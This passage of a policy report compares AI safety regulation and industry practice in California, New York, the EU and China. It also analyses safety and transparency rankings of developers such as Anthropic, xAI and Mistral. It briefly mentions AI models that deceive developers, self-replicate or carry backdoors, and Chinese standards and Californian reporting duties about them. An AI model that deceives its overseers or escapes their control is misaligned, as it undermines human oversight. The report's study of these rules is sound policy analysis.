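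Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, had no shutdown duty. In July 2025 the privacy committee added a requirement for yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the stronger bill despite renewed objections from technology companies. By early September the audit requirement had been removed, and the committee's September analysis lists it first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns".

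| | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Required | Yearly, from 2030 | Not required |
| Size threshold, besides computing power | Over $100 million to train the model | Annual revenue over $100 million | Annual revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
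| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

The September amendments also removed risk assessments of models used inside a company from public view, and contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and it became law on 29 September.

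New York's RAISE Act was weakened in much the same way. An earlier version would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models in the state. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amended law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which California settled on a text that provoked less opposition and legislators elsewhere then moved towards it.

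The pattern has exceptions. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which goes beyond what most companies did voluntarily. SB 53 doesn't simply copy industry practice either. It covers the security of model weights, which Anthropic's proposal for legislators left out, and it attaches penalties to promises that previously had none. Trade associations were still asking for changes to it in September 2025, which suggests that it burdens their members. CSIS was also generalising from a handful of laws, all passed within about a year.

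### Which came first

If regulation drives practice, developers adopt safety measures after a law is passed. But if legislators codify what companies already do, the law is partly an effect of good practice. A finding that developers under a transparency law publish more than developers elsewhere would then be weak evidence that the law made them publish, because legislators may have passed it in a place where the leading developers already did so.

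Comparing jurisdictions could overstate a law's effect if some firms had already adopted the practice it requires. In a hypothetical state, six developers train advanced models, and four already publish safety frameworks. The state makes publication compulsory and the other two comply. In a neighbouring state with no such law, no developer publishes a framework. Someone who compares the two states after the law passes would credit it with six frameworks, while someone who compares the first state before and after would credit it with two.

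Two may be too low, however, because some of the four might have stopped publishing without the law. In the example, the law's effect would then lie between two and six. In its letter, Anthropic warned that without SB 53, competition might lead developers to cut back on safety work and publish less about it. Anthropic wrote the letter to win votes, so it does not prove that companies would have retreated. Still, a company that brands itself on safety notably did not claim that conviction alone would hold the industry to its standards.

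People who think pressure drives practice have a stronger reply. Companies may have written their frameworks because they expected a law, as the model of pre-emptive self-regulation predicts. The timing makes this plausible. CSIS recalls that in 2023 OpenAI was openly calling for the licensing of powerful models, the EU was hurrying to bring generative AI into the AI Act, and governments were gathering in Britain for a summit on AI safety. Companies made their Seoul commitments the following year at another government summit. When California's legislators called the frameworks voluntary, they meant that no statute required them, and companies could still have expected one.

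A safety framework written from conviction looks the same when published as one written to prevent a law, but only the first can be expected to stay as strict if regulation becomes less likely.

CSIS itself describes a "coevolution" in which neither companies nor governments led, the same few developers commented on nearly every text, and the same experts were involved in several laws, codes and reports. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and soon after its veto began chairing a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code and the report that Newsom commissioned, and he is also a lead author of the transparency index. This overlap makes some agreement between laws, expert reports and company policies likely, whoever had the idea first. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same conclusions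 separately.

### Pressure yields paper

Almost every provision dropped from the Californian bills would have constrained what developers could do with their models or let outsiders check on them. Most of the remaining provisions concern writing, publishing and reporting. Someone who thinks pressure mainly produces documents would expect this, since documents are the easiest thing for a company to offer.

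The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory behind this suspicion in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations need the support of outsiders such as funders, regulators and customers. Those outsiders often cannot judge the work directly, so they look for signs of a properly run organisation, such as a written policy or a specialised department, and withdraw support if the signs are missing. But the procedures that impress outsiders may not suit the work, and following them strictly can make it slower or more expensive. Many organisations therefore adopt the procedures officially and let the work continue more or less as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

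This can happen without anyone lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside the organisation assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith, and managers keep inspection light because close inspection would expose contradictions that nobody wants to deal with. A company might set up a safety committee because investors expect one, staff it with sincere people, and never give it a decision early enough to delay a product. The committee's reports would be accurate, but products would come out on the same day as they would have without it.

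Decoupling is easier where outsiders cannot measure results. They can at least measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how likely an AI model is to help someone build a weapon. Most outsiders therefore judge a developer's precautions by the developer's own account.

The chemical industry is a good test because its pollution can be compared with its promises. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American trade association for chemical companies created Responsible Care, a programme that required members to commit to a set of environmental and safety principles. In the programme's early years, no outside body verified that members followed the principles, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

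Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American plants report the toxic chemicals they release. Because larger plants release more, they compared each plant's releases with what would be normal for its size and type of production. They asked which companies had joined and whether members' plants improved faster than those of non-members.

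Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members' plants improved more slowly than non-members' plants. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

The result does not establish cause. Companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data do not capture. Plants also report their own releases, and members may have reported more fully than non-members. Still, dirtier companies usually have more cheap improvements available, so one would have expected members to catch up.

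The finding also changes how to read some of the evidence for outside pressure. Research on the spread of Responsible Care across 195 countries counted which countries joined, and found that customers abroad influenced joining. King and Lenox show that joining can go together with slower improvement. Both results can be true if foreign buyers persuade companies to sign up and nobody checks what the companies do afterwards. The same doubt applies to the studies that counted environmental certificates, but not to Maxwell and colleagues' study of toxic releases.

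### When promises lead to action

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what distinguishes companies that keep such promises from those that do not. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and looked at whether facilities that promised to police their own compliance went on to comply better. The facilities made this promise under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that lowers penalties for companies that find and report their own violations.

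Some facilities followed through on their commitments to self-regulate. They were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own motives but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

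These findings do not fully fit any of the three views. The effect of surveillance supports people who think outside pressure matters, while the effect of an unforced commitment suggests that a company's own motives matter too. The finding about poor compliers raises a problem for Anthropic's argument that a transparency law creates a level playing field. Such a law is meant to bring up to standard the developers that did least before it, and if they resemble Short and Toffel's facilities, they are the most likely to publish a framework without changing what they do. The comparison is loose, though, because officials who oversee AI developers are still working out what a violation looks like, while air pollution inspectors already know.

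The usual reply to the claim that pressure changes only documents is that a published promise can later be enforced. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told her colleagues that developers would write their own protocols, "and then they will have to follow them", as Bloomberg Law reported. SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full text for five years, and employees who work on the most serious risks are protected from retaliation if they report violations to the attorney general. All of this makes it riskier for a company to let its practice depart from its framework than it was when the framework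 was only a blog post.

How much riskier it is depends on whether anyone finds out. The case King and Lenox studied had neither inspections nor penalties. California has penalties, but it dropped a yearly audit that would have compared conduct with documents. It relies instead on employees, incident reports and the attorney general. Illinois will have an audit from 2028, so the reply is stronger there.

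Enforcement may also change what companies promise. A developer that promises to "test every new model for biological risks before release" breaks its word if it skips one test, while one that promises to "test models as appropriate" can skip several and argue that it kept its word. Once breaches carry a penalty, lawyers have a reason to prefer the vaguer promise. A company could then make its policy match its conduct by weakening the policy. In September 2025 the trade associations described what SB 53 would punish as "a possible paperwork error".

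The three views can agree on much of what developers publish, but they differ on what to expect when laws, customers or leaders change.

| Question | Outside pressure drives practice | Leaders and mission decide | Pressure changes only documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the home country matter? | Yes. Stricter home authorities bring more testing and safeguards as well as more disclosure. | Little. Developers in one country differ as much as developers in different countries. | For disclosure only. Stricter countries get longer reports about equally risky models. |
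| Do rules in foreign markets matter? | Yes, for developers that want to sell there, and most for work done once per model, such as testing. | Leading developers change little, because they already do most of what the rules ask. | Developers produce the documents that each market requires and treat their models as before. |
| Does it matter whether customers are consumers or businesses? | Yes. Consumer companies guard against harms that lead to lawsuits, and business suppliers against whatever buyers audit. | Little. Companies with similar customers still differ according to their priorities. | Business suppliers collect more certificates and consumer companies publish more policies, with little change in harm. |
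| When do safety measures appear and disappear? | They appear as a law becomes likely and weaken as it becomes unlikely. | They appear without a serious prospect of law and survive its defeat, but may change with the leadership. | Publications cluster around deadlines and scandals, while testing and release schedules stay the same. |
| Does conduct match the documents? | Yes, where outsiders can check and punish. | Yes, in companies whose leaders mean what they publish, even where nobody checks. | Often not, unless someone inspects closely or the promises are too vague to break. |

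## Do safety scores differ by home country?

American developers score higher on average than Chinese and European ones in two public rankings, the AI Safety Index of July 2026 and the Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025. But scores also differ among American companies. An American company comes first in each ranking, while xAI, also American, is seventh of nine in the Safety Index and shares last place in the Transparency Index. If home authorities shape safety practice, companies from the same country should score alike.

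### Scores in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain, for example, covers whether a company tests for dangerous abilities before release and whether independent experts review those tests. Seven reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. They judged each company against a fixed standard and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores.

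The institute also gave reviewers notes on Chinese law, the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American norms.

| Developer | Home | Score | Published a safety framework | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, with a parent in California | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
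| Meta | US | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

If Google DeepMind is counted as American, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Mistral, the only company from the EU, scores 0.33. The clearest national difference is that all five American companies have published a framework and none of the other four has.

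Having a framework did not guarantee a good score. xAI has one but ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba, which do not. The reviewers found that xAI's framework does not name anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

The American lead also varies widely by domain. The next table averages the published domain grades for each group. These averages are slightly low because the institute rounded the grades down.

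| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

American and Chinese companies score almost the same on current harms. This domain depends less than the others on what a company writes about itself. It covers how models perform on public safety benchmarks, how well safeguards hold up, and which serious incidents have involved the company's products. Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers had expected. In the domains that depend most on published policies and test reports, the gap between American and Chinese companies is more than a full grade.

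So American and Chinese models may be about equally safe to use, and the American companies may mostly document their work better. But incidents also lowered some American grades. xAI got an F in current harms over sexual images linked to Grok, including some of minors, and the reviewers marked Meta down over children's safety. Journalists and American courts may have uncovered more about American products than anyone has about Chinese ones, in which case the near tie makes the Chinese companies look better than they should.

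### How much of the spread region accounts for

With only nine companies, regional averages can differ by chance. A rough check is to calculate how much of the variation in scores region alone explains.

The nine scores average 1.27. The usual measure of their spread, the sum of their squared distances from that average, is 5.72. If every company scored exactly its region's average, the sum would be 3.05. Region therefore accounts for about 53 percent of the spread (3.05 / 5.72).

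Even sorting the nine companies at random into groups of five, three and one would account for 25 percent of the spread on average. A group with one member always fits perfectly because its average is its own score, and Mistral alone supplies 0.89 of the 3.05. Of the 504 ways to sort the companies into groups of these sizes, 37, or about 7 percent, account for at least as much of the spread as the real regions do. Region probably has some connection with the scores, but nine companies are too few to be sure.

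The result also depends on which region Google DeepMind is counted in. If it is grouped with Mistral as European, Europe moves from last place to second, with regional averages of 1.73 for the United States, 1.17 for Europe and 0.74 for China. Region then accounts for only about 30 percent of the spread, hardly more than the 25 percent that random sorting would give.

Whether a company answered the institute's survey accounts for more of the spread in scores than region does. The five that answered have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83, while the other four average 0.58. This split accounts for about 61 percent of the spread, even though it uses only two groups. Sorting the companies into two groups at random would account for 12.5 percent on average.

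The index's design could partly explain this. A company that answers the survey can tell the reviewers about unpublished work, and answering is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Companies with more safety work to describe are also probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer, and it scored the highest of them, but only by a hundredth of a point.

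The American companies also differ widely around their average, and their rankings can change quickly. Anthropic's score is about four times xAI's, and the 2.01-point difference between them is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. In the previous edition, from December 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. By July, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, although the same Californian law covers both.

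Even the regional differences in scores may have little to do with law. The American lead may come partly from having the most capable models. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, using a public leaderboard, and then made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. A company whose model is well behind the best has less reason to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and often less money for the tests. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute made its selection.

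### Scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The transparency index covers more companies but scores only disclosure. Wan and colleagues compared the nine companies based in the United States with the four based elsewhere: Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and AI21 Labs in Israel. The American companies averaged 43.0 out of 100 and the others 35.5.

Wan and colleagues' paper gives Anthropic a score of 46 in one passage and 43 in another, and gives Meta both 31 and 28. The published average of 40.69 for all 13 companies implies a total of 529 points, which only 46 and 31 produce. The calculations here use those two scores, along with 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba from Stanford CRFM's web page for the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

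IBM's score of 95 raises the American average considerably, and the other eight American companies average 36.5. AI21 Labs, which scored 66, likewise raises the non-American average, and the other three companies in that group average 25.3. Dividing all 13 companies into American and non-American accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in their scores, while a random division into groups of nine and four would account for about 8 percent on average. Dividing them by their four home countries accounts for 21 percent, compared with an average of 25 percent for a random division into four groups. In this index, then, home country explains less of the variation in scores than a random grouping typically would.

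The two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have similar results. They average 29 and match on 88 of the 100 indicators, which ties them for the closest match among the 78 possible pairs. A shared legal environment could produce that similarity, but companies that disclose little also match on many indicators because both score zero on them. The other pair with 88 matches is Midjourney and xAI, which are American and score 14 each, so they would match on at least 72 indicators regardless of which ones they satisfied. The minimum for Alibaba and DeepSeek is only 42, so their similarity goes well beyond what their low scores guarantee. However, Alibaba also matches xAI on 84 indicators, and those two companies share neither a country nor a regulator.

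The American lead in this index is mostly in the downstream indicators, which cover what happens after a model's release, such as how many people use it, what effects it has and who oversees the company. Wan and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect how they searched, because documents on these subjects can be harder to find through English queries on Google. To reduce the problem, a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searches for the two Chinese companies.

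The team also had an AI agent search the same sources for the six companies that had not submitted their own reports. The agent found more than the human searchers on 14 downstream indicators for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral. The researchers added whatever was relevant, so what the humans had missed did not lower the final scores. But the gaps suggest that ordinary searching misses the most in the downstream domain, where the American lead is largest, and that some material probably remained unfound.

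The researchers add that some of their categories may reflect American or Western ideas. For example, Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in ways that the oversight indicators do not cover. The AI Safety Index has a similar problem. Developers get credit on some of its indicators for joining voluntary schemes set up by the EU or the G7 group of wealthy democracies, but Chinese developers answer mainly to binding rules at home and have less reason to join.

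Who prepared each company's report matters more than any of this. Seven companies prepared their own and could include information they had never published. The researchers wrote the other six from public sources. Six of the nine American companies prepared their own reports, but only one of the four non-American companies did.

| Who prepared the report | American companies | Companies based elsewhere |
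|---|---|---|
| The company | 52.2 (IBM 95, Writer 72, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31) | 66 (AI21 Labs) |
| The researchers | 24.7 (Anthropic 46, Midjourney 14, xAI 14) | 25.3 (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18) |
| Average of all | 43.0 | 35.5 |

The American lead disappears among companies with the same kind of report. American and foreign companies score almost equally when the researchers wrote the reports. The only foreign company that wrote its own report scores above the average for American companies that did the same. American companies lead overall because more of them wrote their own reports.

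Nationality may still matter, because agreeing to write a report is itself a decision to be open, and home country could influence it. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend only on public information, such as whether the company has released its model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. So the companies that took part seem somewhat more open in general, and comparing only companies with the same kind of report may remove some real difference between countries along with the bias.

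Companies are also becoming less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Baidu and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) were among the companies outside the United States that declined or did not reply. Several American companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, also declined.

### Mistral's record

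Every conclusion about the EU in these rankings depends on Mistral, so it matters whether its low scores come from weak safety work or from how the rankings measure safety.

The AI Safety Index panel gave Mistral an F in five of the six domains and a D- in information sharing. Mistral's documents for Mistral Large 3, the model the panel considered, mention no tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers. The company's models also did poorly on the safety benchmarks, which test the models directly, so missing documentation cannot explain those results.

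Mistral's transparency score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. It lost 15 of those 37 points on indicators about the resources that go into a model. Part of the fall may come from changes in how the index works. The researchers made many indicators stricter, and Mistral stopped preparing its own report. Its flagship model also changed, from one with weights anyone could download to a closed one.

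Mistral's 2025 score was low overall, though not in every category. The company tells customers a fair amount about using its models safely but almost nothing about how they could be misused. It earned none of the points for disclosing risks and how it evaluates them. It got 80 percent on protections for businesses that build on its models, slightly above the average for all 13 companies, and matched the average of 43 percent on monitoring after release.

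Of the seven companies in the index that signed the EU's Code of Practice in full, including its safety chapter, Mistral has the lowest transparency score. The chapter calls for a written framework, but Mistral had not published one by June 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has given the AI Office unpublished documents or considers its models outside the AI Act's most advanced class, to which the chapter applies.

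Mistral objected to the ranking, as the news agency AFP reported in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* ("Mistral last in a ranking on AI risk management"). The company said the criteria suit closed models and penalise open-weight ones, which customers can download and modify. It argued that customers of open models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build the safety controls they need. It also said it complies with the AI Act. Tegmark replied that he had expected more from a European company, and that Mistral had ignored the questionnaire despite many requests.

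The objection has some merit for particular indicators. One measures whether a developer stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data). A company that hosts its model can restrict this, but a company that gives the weights away largely cannot. The objection does not explain why Mistral came last, though, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models, as AFP pointed out, and all three scored higher. It also does not excuse the lack of tests before release, which matter more for an open model because the company cannot recall it once people have downloaded it.

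Mistral's leaders have also been openly sceptical about frontier risk, and the institute's reviewers judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French commission of inquiry that current models can find software vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he claimed that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted. He may have exaggerated for commercial reasons, since he was arguing that the French army should not depend on an American supplier. But if he was right, Mistral was selling a model with serious offensive abilities and had published no tests of them.

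He has not softened his position since the July ranking. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that he had told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate hides his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down.

Mistral has released one safety product since the ranking, a small open model called Shieldstral that screens text and images. The business using it writes a question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the model scores how likely the answer is to be yes. Mistral claims in *Introducing Shieldstral* that it outperforms models up to seven times its size. But in The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, it ties with an OpenAI model about seven times its size on standard text tests, at 84.9 percent, and scores lower, 91.3 percent to 94.1, when the rules differ from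 those used in training. These are Mistral's own figures, and nobody outside the company had validated them when the French site Developpez published *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*.

Shieldstral gives customers a tool for building their own controls, as Mistral argues they should. It would not satisfy the reviewers, who wanted a safety framework and evidence of testing for dangerous abilities. A filter also protects only the systems whose operators install it, and someone who downloads a model to carry out cyberattacks will not install one.

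On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, with a trillion parameters. Mistral says the model leads all open models on several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity, and planned to release the weights at the end of that month. The release will be a better test of Mistral's practice than the July ranking, because the model is more capable, the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August, and Mistral advertises the model's skill in a field that other developers treat as dangerous. If Mistral publishes no assessment of that risk, it will be harder to argue that its July ranking only reflected its practice before the rules took effect.

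### Other European developers

The rankings include hardly any other European companies, which makes it hard to tell whether Mistral is typical. The Decoder's report on the French inquiry described Mistral as the only EU company with competitive language models. Earlier editions of the transparency index covered more European companies. Stability AI, a British company known for image generation, scored well above average in 2023 and was among the four most transparent developers. Aleph Alpha, a German company, took part in 2024 and earned roughly half its points by disclosing information it had not published before. By 2025 Aleph Alpha had changed its business and was no longer in the index, and Stability AI did not answer the researchers' invitation.

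## How Chinese rules shape what Chinese developers test and disclose

Chinese law requires developers to report their safety work mainly to officials, so a Chinese company with a poor disclosure score may have done testing that the public cannot read about. The law requires extensive testing, with question banks, sample sizes and pass marks, but nearly all of it concerns what chatbots say to the public. It gives far less attention to catastrophic risks, the subject of California's SB 53.

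### How a public service gets clearance

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government ministries and agencies issued jointly in 2023. They cover anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or an interface that other software calls. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out banned content, which ranges from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to obscenity and false information. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for this content as its producer, so a company cannot simply blame the user whose prompt produced it.

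Article 17 adds two duties for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed how this works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through it. The author, who writes under a pseudonym, found that the sources sometimes contradicted each other and that the procedure kept changing. The usual order is roughly this:

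1. The company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Lawyers regard this as largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company tests the model against a technical standard and writes a report on its own results.
3. It sends officials the report, its service agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
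4. It gives the provincial office of the regulator test accounts, and officials or their contractors try the model before launch.
5. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. Once the regulator accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name, and the company can launch.

Both filings are still required. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), of the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, describe a "dual filing" requirement, under which the algorithm is filed with the central regulator and the generative AI service with its provincial office.

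Observers disagree about whether this counts as a licence. Bit Wise cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks officials turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. A company cannot formally fail, but it may spend a long time adjusting its model while the product stays offline.

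Nobody outside the government can tell how often that happens, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. Bit Wise gives a total of 190 by August 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications that run on someone else's filed model had completed a simpler local registration. In September and October, 133 services completed the full filing, about two a day. A lawyer interviewed for Bit Wise said in 2024 that the regulator was struggling to keep up with a much smaller number. At the present rate, officials probably examine most services quickly or rely heavily on the companies' own reports.

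Chinese developers face a check before release that American developers do not. Tegmark's complaint that American companies can sell a model without convincing anyone it is safe would not apply to a chatbot in China. But Chinese companies have to prove something different from what Tegmark has in mind.

### What the assessment tests

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. The document lists 31 risks in five groups and requires providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them.

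| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
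| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Providers must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it every week, and refresh the test questions every month. The assessment then applies these pass marks:

| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the listed risks |
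| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the listed risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test stops a company from avoiding trouble by making its chatbot refuse anything that touches on politics. The questions the chatbot should answer have to include some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", and the chatbot has to give acceptable answers to them.

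A model can reach the 90 percent pass mark while failing every question on some risks, because every bad answer counts the same. Up to 100 of the 1,000 sampled answers may contain a listed risk. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted bank, with 2,000 questions, and includes the minimum of 20 on trade secrets. A sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, so a model that got every one wrong would lose one percentage point. The eight risks in the first group need at least 400 questions, a fifth of such a bank, so a model that got all of those wrong would fail. The test is therefore strictest on the risks with the most questions, which are political content and discrimination.

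The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs its own, three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. This puts named individuals at personal risk, which an American system card does not do. But a provider that misses a requirement can still file a report saying it has met the requirements only "partially", with an explanation and a plan.

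TC260-003 mentions catastrophic risk in a general clause near the beginning. Under this clause, providers should watch for AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks, so a company can pass the assessment without any test questions on them.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard that followed, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and puts the 90 percent mark for answers in its main text, but moves most of the other numbers to an appendix marked "for reference". It also calls for checks against backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), adds rules for models that run on phones, and extends the question banks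 to every language a service supports. It omits the clause on deception, self-replication and weapons.

The technical rules covered catastrophic risk less thoroughly in 2025 than in 2024, even though models had grown more capable. Alibaba's cloud company helped draft both documents, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) helped draft the first, and DeepSeek helped draft the second. The companies could therefore have objected to the clause that was dropped, but nothing in either text shows that they did. The drafters may simply have dropped it because it had no test attached.

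Even the content rules may be hard to enforce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, is unsure how far officials can hold companies to its stricter provisions, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese developers replace their models.

### Labels, incidents and who sees what

The Interim Measures require providers to label generated images and video. More detailed rules, in effect since 1 September 2025, require both a noticeable label, such as a caption, and a hidden one in the file's metadata, which online platforms can read when someone uploads the file. Compliance with this duty is more visible than with any other Chinese duty, because anyone can check whether a company's images carry the label.

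Incident reporting is also mostly about content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or suspend users who break the law through the service, keep records and report the violations. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, such as breaches and outages, within hours. Neither set of rules has an equivalent of California's duty to report a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

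Officials can also inspect a provider at any time and ask where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, which makes it easier for companies to hand over sensitive material but also keeps what officials learn within the government.

| Information | Goes to officials | Reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the security assessment | Yes | No |
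| Test questions and blocked keywords | Yes | No |
| Access to the model before launch | Yes, through test accounts | No |
| Sources of training data | On request | No general duty |
| Reports of illegal content | Yes | No |
| Model name and filing number | Yes | Yes, displayed in the product |
| Intended users, limits of the service, summary of the model | Yes | Yes, on the homepage or in the service agreement |
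| Labels on generated images and video | Where officials check | Yes |

Unlike the European and Californian rules, Chinese law does not require the largest developers to publish anything about severe risks. DeepSeek therefore has no legal reason to publish the test results that a researcher might score it on.

### Services outside the rules

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This fits a concern with what citizens read, since nobody outside the organisation sees the output, but it is less suited to the risk of losing control of a model. A company could train a very capable model and use it internally for a year, to write code or run experiments, without any duty under the Measures to assess it. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on internal use.

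The Measures seem not to cover services sold only to businesses if the public cannot reach them, but people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and sometimes include products meant only for companies. Bit Wise suggests that the extra requirements for public products may push some developers towards business customers, or lead them to launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. There are no figures on how many have done so.

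Overseas users get the least protection from the system. The filing protects the mainland public, and the Measures do not require developers to test a product before offering it in Brazil or Germany. They also seem to require no testing of open model weights that anyone can download, as long as the developer does not also run the model as a service in China. Since Chinese developers release many of their models this way, much of the world uses them without the keyword filters and monitoring staff that the Chinese standard requires for services in China.

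Article 20 lets the regulator have technical measures taken against services from abroad that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Foreign companies can avoid the Chinese rules by staying out of the market, but Chinese companies that want customers at home have to follow them.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese documents

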